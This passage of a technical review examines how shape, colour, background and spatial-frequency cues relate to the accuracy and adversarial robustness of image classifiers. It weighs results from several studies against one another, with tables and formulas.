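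Refitting recovers only part of the lost accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network trained with a budget of 0.5 reaches 88.34%, so this architecture can do at least that well. Relative to that figure, refitting recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost at a budget of 4. For the ImageNet ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 3, refitting recovered 1.2 of the 13 points that separate that network from the standard one. The information needed to recover the rest is either missing from the features or present in a form that a linear layer cannot use.

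The original last layer learned from attacked images, whose features differ somewhat from those of clean images, so some of the gain from refitting may come from correcting this mismatch rather than from unused features. Refitting a second copy of the last layer on attacked images would show how much of the gain comes from extra training alone. Carletti and colleagues did not examine whether the recovered information is texture, but repeating the cue-conflict test after refitting would show this.

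### Information that the classifier does not use

Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, had already addressed the related puzzle that a robust network's last hidden layer seems to retain most of an image, although the network classifies less accurately than a standard one. One can reconstruct a photograph quite well from this layer by starting with random noise and adjusting the pixels until the layer's output matches the photograph's. This works even for images unlike the training data.

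Their answer distinguishes the information in a representation from the information that the classifier can use. For a small change δ of ℓ2 size ε, the largest possible shift in the representation z is approximately

$$\max_{\delta}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x+\delta)\,\big\|\,p(z\mid x)\big) \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\lambda_1$$

KL measures the difference between two probability distributions, and λ₁ is the sensitivity of the representation in its most sensitive direction. Adversarial training keeps this difference small. Terzi and colleagues define *effective information* as what the representation still reveals about an image after one adds noise to the weights, with more noise where the loss tolerates it. They derive that lower sensitivity means less effective information, even if the network without noise keeps almost every detail of the image.

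Reconstructed images are only rough evidence of how much information a representation holds, because their quality also depends on the search. When Terzi and colleagues perturbed the weights once at the start, the search needed about 200 steps instead of 8,000 and gave much better images. They also reconstructed images from the noisy representations to show what the classifier effectively uses. From these images, they report that green is strongly associated with the class "frog" in CIFAR-10, an example of a robust feature that is not necessarily a good one.

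If robust networks retain details that their original task did not need, those details should help with other tasks. Terzi and colleagues tested this by fitting a new last layer, and the normalisation layer just before it, for each of several other datasets. The table compares ResNet-50s first trained on ImageNet, the robust one with an ℓ2 budget of 3.

| New task | Robust | Standard |
|---|---|---|
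| House numbers (SVHN) | 76.90% | 50.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.78% | 84.72% |
| Bird species | 35.91% | 53.58% |
| Dog breeds | 66.25% | 88.39% |

The robust network did better on house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10, and worse on birds and dogs. Terzi and colleagues attribute this to how far each task is from ImageNet. The difference may also be due to fine detail, since CIFAR-10 and SVHN images are only 32 pixels wide, while bird species and dog breeds often differ in small markings. The dog photographs come from ImageNet itself, which also favours the standard network.

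Terzi and colleagues also prove that a new linear layer cannot be more sensitive to the input, by their measure, than the features beneath it. They take this to mean that any classifier built on robust features is robust. But the limit depends on the sensitivity of the features as a whole, including the easily attacked ones that the original last layer ignored. A refitted layer can give those features large weights and lose most of its robust accuracy without exceeding the limit, so the proof is consistent with the refitting results of Carletti and colleagues.

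## How much of robust accuracy shape and colour explain

Shape and colour could explain the accuracy of robust networks in three senses. They could account for the level of accuracy, if a network that used only shape and colour would be almost as accurate. They could account for the difference between robust and standard networks, if giving a standard network the same biases made it robust. Or they could predict which of many networks are the most robust. Evidence for one of these need not be evidence for another. For example, if every network drew nine tenths of its accuracy from shape, shape would account for most of the level but not for any difference between networks.

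### The level of accuracy, and the part backgrounds play

On ImageNet, mean colour alone accounts for less than 1% of a robust network's above-chance accuracy. Silhouettes account for about 5% when the network must name the exact class, and very roughly 60% when it chooses among 16 broad categories. None of these tests combined the two cues, and all measured accuracy without an attack, so the contribution of shape and colour to robust accuracy is unknown.

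Robust networks also use the background. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested 20 adversarially trained ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s, with ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. They call a background a *spurious* feature, one that occurs with a class in the training images but does not make an object a member of that class. The *core* features are those of the object itself.

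One test used ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and pastes objects onto new backgrounds. The new background comes from another photograph of the same class in one set of images and from a random class in the other. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two sets. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had a larger gap than their standard counterparts, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. A ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds no longer matched the objects, while the standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7%.

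A random background can suggest a wrong class as well as fail to suggest the right one, so the gap does not measure reliance alone. The 18.9% includes cases in which the random background misled the network about an object it might have recognised against a plain background.

A second test uses Waterbirds, a dataset of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the training images, land birds appear over land and water birds over water. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained a new last layer to tell the two kinds of bird apart. When the background did not match the bird, accuracy fell more for all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks than for the standard ones. Because the last layer was new, this result applies to the networks' features, not to the original classifiers.

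Photographs from outside ImageNet give less direct evidence. ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual places, positions and orientations. Adversarially trained networks kept a smaller fraction of their ImageNet accuracy on it than standard networks did. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and similar corruptions to the whole picture, both kinds of network kept nearly the same fraction. Gavrikov and Keuper likewise report that a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 kept 54.6% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 54.0% for its standard counterpart.

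Moayeri and colleagues attribute the ObjectNet result to spurious features, but orientation may account for part of it. In tests by Gavrikov and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50 classified 73.91% of rotated images correctly, while the version trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 classified 63.75% correctly. This 10-point gap is more than twice the gap between the same networks in the colour test, where the objects were upright.

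Moayeri and colleagues added noise to either the object or the background and measured how much more accuracy fell when the noise was on the object, adjusting for each network's general sensitivity to noise. On RIVAL10, a dataset with ten broad classes, the networks became less sensitive to the object relative to the background as the ℓ2 budget grew, and ℓ∞ training also reduced this relative sensitivity. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the effect remained for ℓ2 training but not for ℓ∞ training.

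The same team repeated its tests on six more architectures and found the same overall pattern, although some ℓ∞ networks relied on backgrounds less than standard networks did. All of this evidence comes from one team, and the 20 main networks come from one public collection, so the background effect needs independent confirmation.

Only one of these experiments measured how much a cue helps accuracy under attack. Moayeri and colleagues fine-tuned networks on each of the two ImageNet-9 sets and attacked them with the same norm and budget used in their original training. The networks were more accurate when backgrounds matched the objects, and in nearly all cases the gain was larger under attack than on clean images.

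A network's reliance on background probably overlaps with its reliance on colour. Sky, water and grass are large areas of fairly uniform colour, so a network that recognises a frog partly by the green around it is using both background and colour. A large drop in accuracy when backgrounds are changed therefore shows that the object's own colour and shape do not explain all of the network's accuracy, but it does not show that the network uses any cue besides colour.

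### Why an attacked network should use more cues

Moayeri and colleagues also derived background reliance from a simple model. A linear predictor with weights θ estimates a number from several normally distributed features. Only the core features determine the number, but the spurious ones are correlated with them. If σ_θ is the standard deviation of the prediction error and ε the attacker's budget, the average loss under attack is

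$$\Big(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\Big)\sigma_\theta^2 + \Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\Big)^2$$

The norm of the weights is the ℓ2 norm under an ℓ2 attack and the sum of the weights' absolute values under an ℓ∞ attack. The best predictor ignores the spurious features when there is no attacker, but under attack it may have a larger prediction error in exchange for a smaller norm.

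An invented example shows how using a spurious feature can reduce the norm of a model's weights. Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature always have the same value. A weight of ½ on each gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on the core feature, but lowers the ℓ2 norm from 1 to 0.71. An ℓ2 attack is then less effective because it has to divide its budget between two features. The sum of the absolute weights stays at 1, so an ℓ∞ attack is as effective as before. But if the spurious feature is three times as large as the core feature, a weight of ⅓ on the spurious feature alone gives the same predictions, and the sum falls to ⅓.

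This agrees with the contrast-and-area account. A background covers much of the picture, often with low contrast, so it should survive ℓ2 attacks better than ℓ∞ attacks. The model assumes that core and spurious features are separate inputs, but Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that real features can be entangled, and give colour as an example.

They then showed that a colour cue can raise robust accuracy even without adversarial training. They added 0.25 to the red values of most CIFAR-10 images in five classes, and to the green values of most images in the other five. ResNet-18s trained normally on these images were more accurate when the link between tint and class was stronger. This gain in accuracy was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images.

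The size of the tint explains why it was so useful. To make a red-tinted image equally red and green, an attacker must lower 1,024 red values and raise 1,024 green values by 0.125 each. That takes an ℓ2 change of

$$0.125 \times \sqrt{2048} \approx 5.7$$

which is more than any of the CIFAR-10 budgets that Carletti and colleagues used in training. The tint still only narrows ten classes down to five, so it cannot support high accuracy by itself.

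### Shape preference without adversarial training

If a preference for shape caused robustness, networks that acquire that preference by other means should also be robust. Gavrikov and Keuper measured shape bias and robust accuracy in their 48 ResNet-50s, 15 of which were adversarially trained networks or their baseline. They attacked each network with 40 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255, an eighth of the usual 4/255, because networks without adversarial training fail almost completely under larger attacks.

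The attack's step size was 2/255, four times the budget, so each step pushes every pixel value to one of its two limits. Smaller steps would let the attack try values in between, and might find more errors.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Shape bias | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.15% | 0.21 | 18.39% |
| Stylised images only | 60.18% | 0.81 | 12.33% |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 74.59% | 0.33 | 22.47% |
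| DeepAugment and AugMix (heavy image distortion) | 75.80% | 0.52 | 40.40% |
| Modern PyTorch procedure | 80.34% | 0.17 | 39.90% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 0.05 | 75.58% | 0.24 | 46.86% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | 74.14% | 0.34 | 61.23% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 3 | 62.83% | 0.65 | 59.47% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 1/255 | 72.04% | 0.45 | 66.39% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 54.53% | 0.72 | 52.57% |

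The network trained only on stylised images has the strongest shape bias in the table and the lowest accuracy under attack. Its lower clean accuracy does not explain its low accuracy under attack, since it also keeps a smaller share of its clean accuracy than the standard network does (about 20% versus 24%).

Two other networks have almost the same shape bias and clean accuracy. One, trained on stylised and ordinary images, has a shape bias of 0.33 and a clean accuracy of 74.59%. The other, adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, has a shape bias of 0.34 and a clean accuracy of 74.14%. Under attack, the adversarially trained network is nearly 39 percentage points more accurate, so shape bias as measured on cue-conflict images cannot be what makes it robust.

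Robustness also rises without much change in shape bias. This is clearest in the weakest forms of adversarial training, where a budget of 0.05 adds about 28 points of robust accuracy but only 0.03 of shape bias. A network trained with the modern PyTorch procedure is more than twice as accurate under attack as the standard network, despite having a lower shape bias.

Stylised training is an imperfect test because the cue-conflict images also come from style transfer. A network trained on stylised images may have learned to cope with such images rather than to prefer shape in general. Other interventions avoid this problem. In Kihara and colleagues' study, a student of an event-camera network had a shape bias of 37.5% without any training on stylised images, compared with 21.2% for the standard ResNet-34.

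The attacks on the student were PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of the full budget. All ℓ∞ budgets were 1/255 or less, and AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, was not used. The student was more accurate than the standard network at these budgets. This gain disappeared when both networks were trained for longer with stronger augmentation, but the student kept its advantages on sketches and altered hues.

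Kihara and colleagues repeated the experiment on five architectures, with two attacks and three budgets, and found an improvement in 19 of 30 comparisons. Most of the exceptions came from the two largest networks. ConvNeXt-Base, a recent CNN, lost 15.6 points under PGD at 0.25/255, and RepLKNet-31B, a CNN with very large filters, lost 20.7 points under FGSM at 1/255. Both networks became less robust even though their preference for shape had grown stronger.

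Two further students show that reliance on shape and robustness do not always go together. The first learned from the ResNet-34 that Kihara and colleagues had trained on Canny edge maps. It reached 27.9% on sketches, against 23.7% for the standard network, but lost more accuracy when high-frequency noise was added (35.5 points against 29.6). The second learned from a network trained on differences between two altered grey versions of each photograph, a simple imitation of event-camera data. It reached only 20.5% on sketches but was more robust. The area under its curve of PGD accuracy against budget was 10.2, compared with 6.2 for the standard network, 8.9 for the event-camera student and 24.1 for the adversarially trained network.

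Edge maps can also serve as training images. In *Robustifying Deep Vision Models Through Shape Sensitization*, Tripathi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) laid the edge map of one photograph over a shuffled version of another and gave the mixture the edge map's label. The shuffled photograph usually had the greater weight, so the network had to find a faint but coherent outline among strong, misleading edges. These mixtures made up half of each training batch.

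For ResNet-50, this training raised accuracy on edge images from 13.75% to 35.62% and on cue-conflict shapes from 18.20% to 21.41%, but left accuracy on silhouettes unchanged. It also lowered the error score on ImageNet-C from 75.0 to 58.5. These results support the view that training on shape can improve robustness to noise, blur and other corruptions. They are not direct evidence about adversarial attacks, because the robustness tests used corrupted images, artistic renditions and difficult natural photographs.

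Robustness to the image corruptions in ImageNet-C is nearly unrelated to adversarial robustness. Across Gavrikov and Keuper's 48 networks, accuracy under PGD did not correlate with most other measures of generalisation. Claims about adversarial robustness therefore need evidence beyond ImageNet-C results.

Tripathi and colleagues report that an ordinary large transformer, ViT-L, chose the shape in 40.39% of cue-conflict images before any training on edge maps. That is close to the 43.98% for the ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. ViT-L was not trained for shape preference or robustness, so if it proved as fragile as other standard networks under the same attack, it would be clear evidence that shape preference can occur without robustness.

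All these interventions indicate that a shape preference alone does not make networks robust at small perturbation budgets. It could still contribute to robustness within adversarial training. Researchers could test this by adversarially training networks on images in which only texture predicts the label. If these networks preferred texture but were as robust as other adversarially trained networks, the usual shape preference would be a by-product of adversarial training.

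### Predicting which networks are more robust

Gavrikov and Keuper used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the networks in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. They used a single architecture because earlier studies mixed architectures, which can create a correlation unrelated to the bias. They also ran every test on the same computer system with the same image processing, since published accuracies often come from inconsistent procedures.

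Shape bias correlated strongly and negatively with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and two closely related test sets. Among the 33 networks outside the adversarial series, it correlated moderately with accuracy on sketches, renditions and stylised images, but not with accuracy under attack. In the adversarial series, robust accuracy rose with shape bias up to about 0.5 and then fell. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that a balance of shape and texture may work best.

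The small attack budget may also explain this peak. An attack of 0.5/255 hardly affects networks trained with large budgets. The network trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 keeps 96% of its clean accuracy under the attack, so its score of 52.57% is low because its clean accuracy is low. A stronger attack would probably move the peak towards networks with larger training budgets and stronger shape biases.

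Dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy removes the peak. The rank correlation between this ratio and shape bias, calculated from the published figures, is 0.98 across the 15 networks of the adversarial series. On its own, this correlation is the strongest evidence that shape bias predicts robustness.

The correlation would also appear if the training budget determined both shape bias and the ratio. These networks differ only in the norm and size of the attacks used in training, and a larger budget raises both shape bias and the ratio, so the series can't separate the effect of shape bias from that of the budget. The 33 other networks vary in shape bias for other reasons, and the correlation is absent among them. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that their adversarially trained networks are too alike to prove or exclude a causal link.

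Spatial frequency predicted robust accuracy better than shape did. Among all 48 networks, those that kept more of their accuracy on blurred images tended to withstand the attack better, and those that could classify high-frequency images tended to withstand it less well. Shape bias correlated with accuracy on blurred images at 0.66, so a shape bias and a low-frequency bias often occur together. But the network trained only on stylised images has the strongest shape bias, uses low frequencies less than average, and is among the least robust. That pattern fits the contrast-and-area account better than one based on shape.

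Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, reached a similar conclusion for corruptions. They trained ResNet-50 models on 100 ImageNet classes, one with each of 39 image alterations and one with none. They compared the models' shape bias with their accuracy on 17 sets of altered images, grouped into five that change the style of the picture and 12 that degrade it with noise, blur and similar changes.

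As shape bias increased, accuracy usually rose on the style group and fell on the noise group. Golpayegani and colleagues conclude that raising shape bias does not reliably make a network robust. They fitted curves to the results but reported no correlation coefficients, and they did not use adversarial attacks. The style group also includes the cue-conflict images they used to calculate shape bias, which explains part of the rise in accuracy on that group.

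They also report that some alterations improved accuracy on both ordinary and altered images, so improving one need not reduce the other. For instance, stretching parts of the image along a grid raised ordinary accuracy from 89.06% to 94.92% and average accuracy on altered images from 38.85% to 42.98%. The gain in ordinary accuracy is less certain than these figures suggest. Every ordinary accuracy they list corresponds to a whole number of images out of 256, their batch size, so these figures probably come from a single batch. The baseline also had only half as many training images as the other networks.

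### The case for texture as a cause of errors

The best argument for the opposite view is that if misleading textures cause most confident errors, a network that relied less on texture should make fewer of them. *Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) examines ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks misclassify with high confidence. It reports that over 90% of them contain a texture other than the one most typical of the true class.

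To identify the texture in a photograph, they first recorded how a network classifies pictures of plain textures, such as stripes or honeycomb. They then compared the network's output for the photograph with its typical output for each texture and chose the closest match. If the network classifies a photograph of a lizard as "honeycomb", the photograph therefore tends to count as having a honeycomb texture, whatever caused the error.

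This makes the result partly circular. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that networks misclassify, so a network's output for one of them will rarely resemble its output for a texture typical of the true class. Hoak and colleagues checked the method with ten people, who chose the same texture as the method in 61% of cases, compared with 25% expected from guessing. This shows that the method often finds a visible texture, but the check used ordinary ImageNet photographs, not those in ImageNet-A.

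Gavrikov and Keuper's results also suggest the opposite, since only networks with a strong texture bias did notably better on ImageNet-A. The best of them had a shape bias of 0.17 and classified 16.73% of the photographs correctly, while the adversarially trained networks scored about 2%. Tripathi and colleagues did raise ResNet-50's score from 2.0% to 5.4% by training on edge maps, so shape can help, but it is not the main difference between good and bad networks on this test.

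### More accurate robust networks

Most measurements of these biases come from ResNets, which are far from the most accurate robust networks. The robust XCiT transformers that Gavrikov and colleagues tested have higher clean accuracy than the ResNets at the same ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. In the table, clean accuracy is measured on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the other columns use 16 categories.

| Robust network | Clean accuracy | Shape accuracy, cue-conflict | Silhouettes | High-pass | Altered contrast |
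|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.49% | 42.27% | 56.88% | 25.86% | 23.62% |
| ResNet-50 | 63.86% | 43.05% | 58.75% | 30.70% | 29.25% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 68.41% | 44.92% | 63.75% | 30.94% | 33.12% |
| XCiT-S12 | 72.34% | 46.80% | 63.75% | 36.95% | 47.62% |
| XCiT-L12 | 73.76% | 48.83% | 69.38% | 41.95% | 47.38% |

The most accurate network scores 21 points higher than the least accurate on clean images, but less than 7 points higher on shape accuracy for cue-conflict images. It scores 16 points higher on images with only fine detail and 24 points higher on images with altered contrast. The more accurate networks therefore gain the most on faint and fine cues, which robust ResNets use least.

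The transformers and ResNets come from different groups with different training procedures, so architecture may not be the cause. The comparison still shows that two networks with the same training budget can differ greatly in which cues they can use. An estimate of what shape and colour contribute to a ResNet-50 with 63% clean accuracy therefore can't be assumed to apply to a transformer with 74%. The transformer's extra accuracy could come from better use of shape, from faint textures that ResNets miss, or from combinations of cues. Separating these explanations would require single-cue and cue-removal tests on the transformer itself, with and without an attack.
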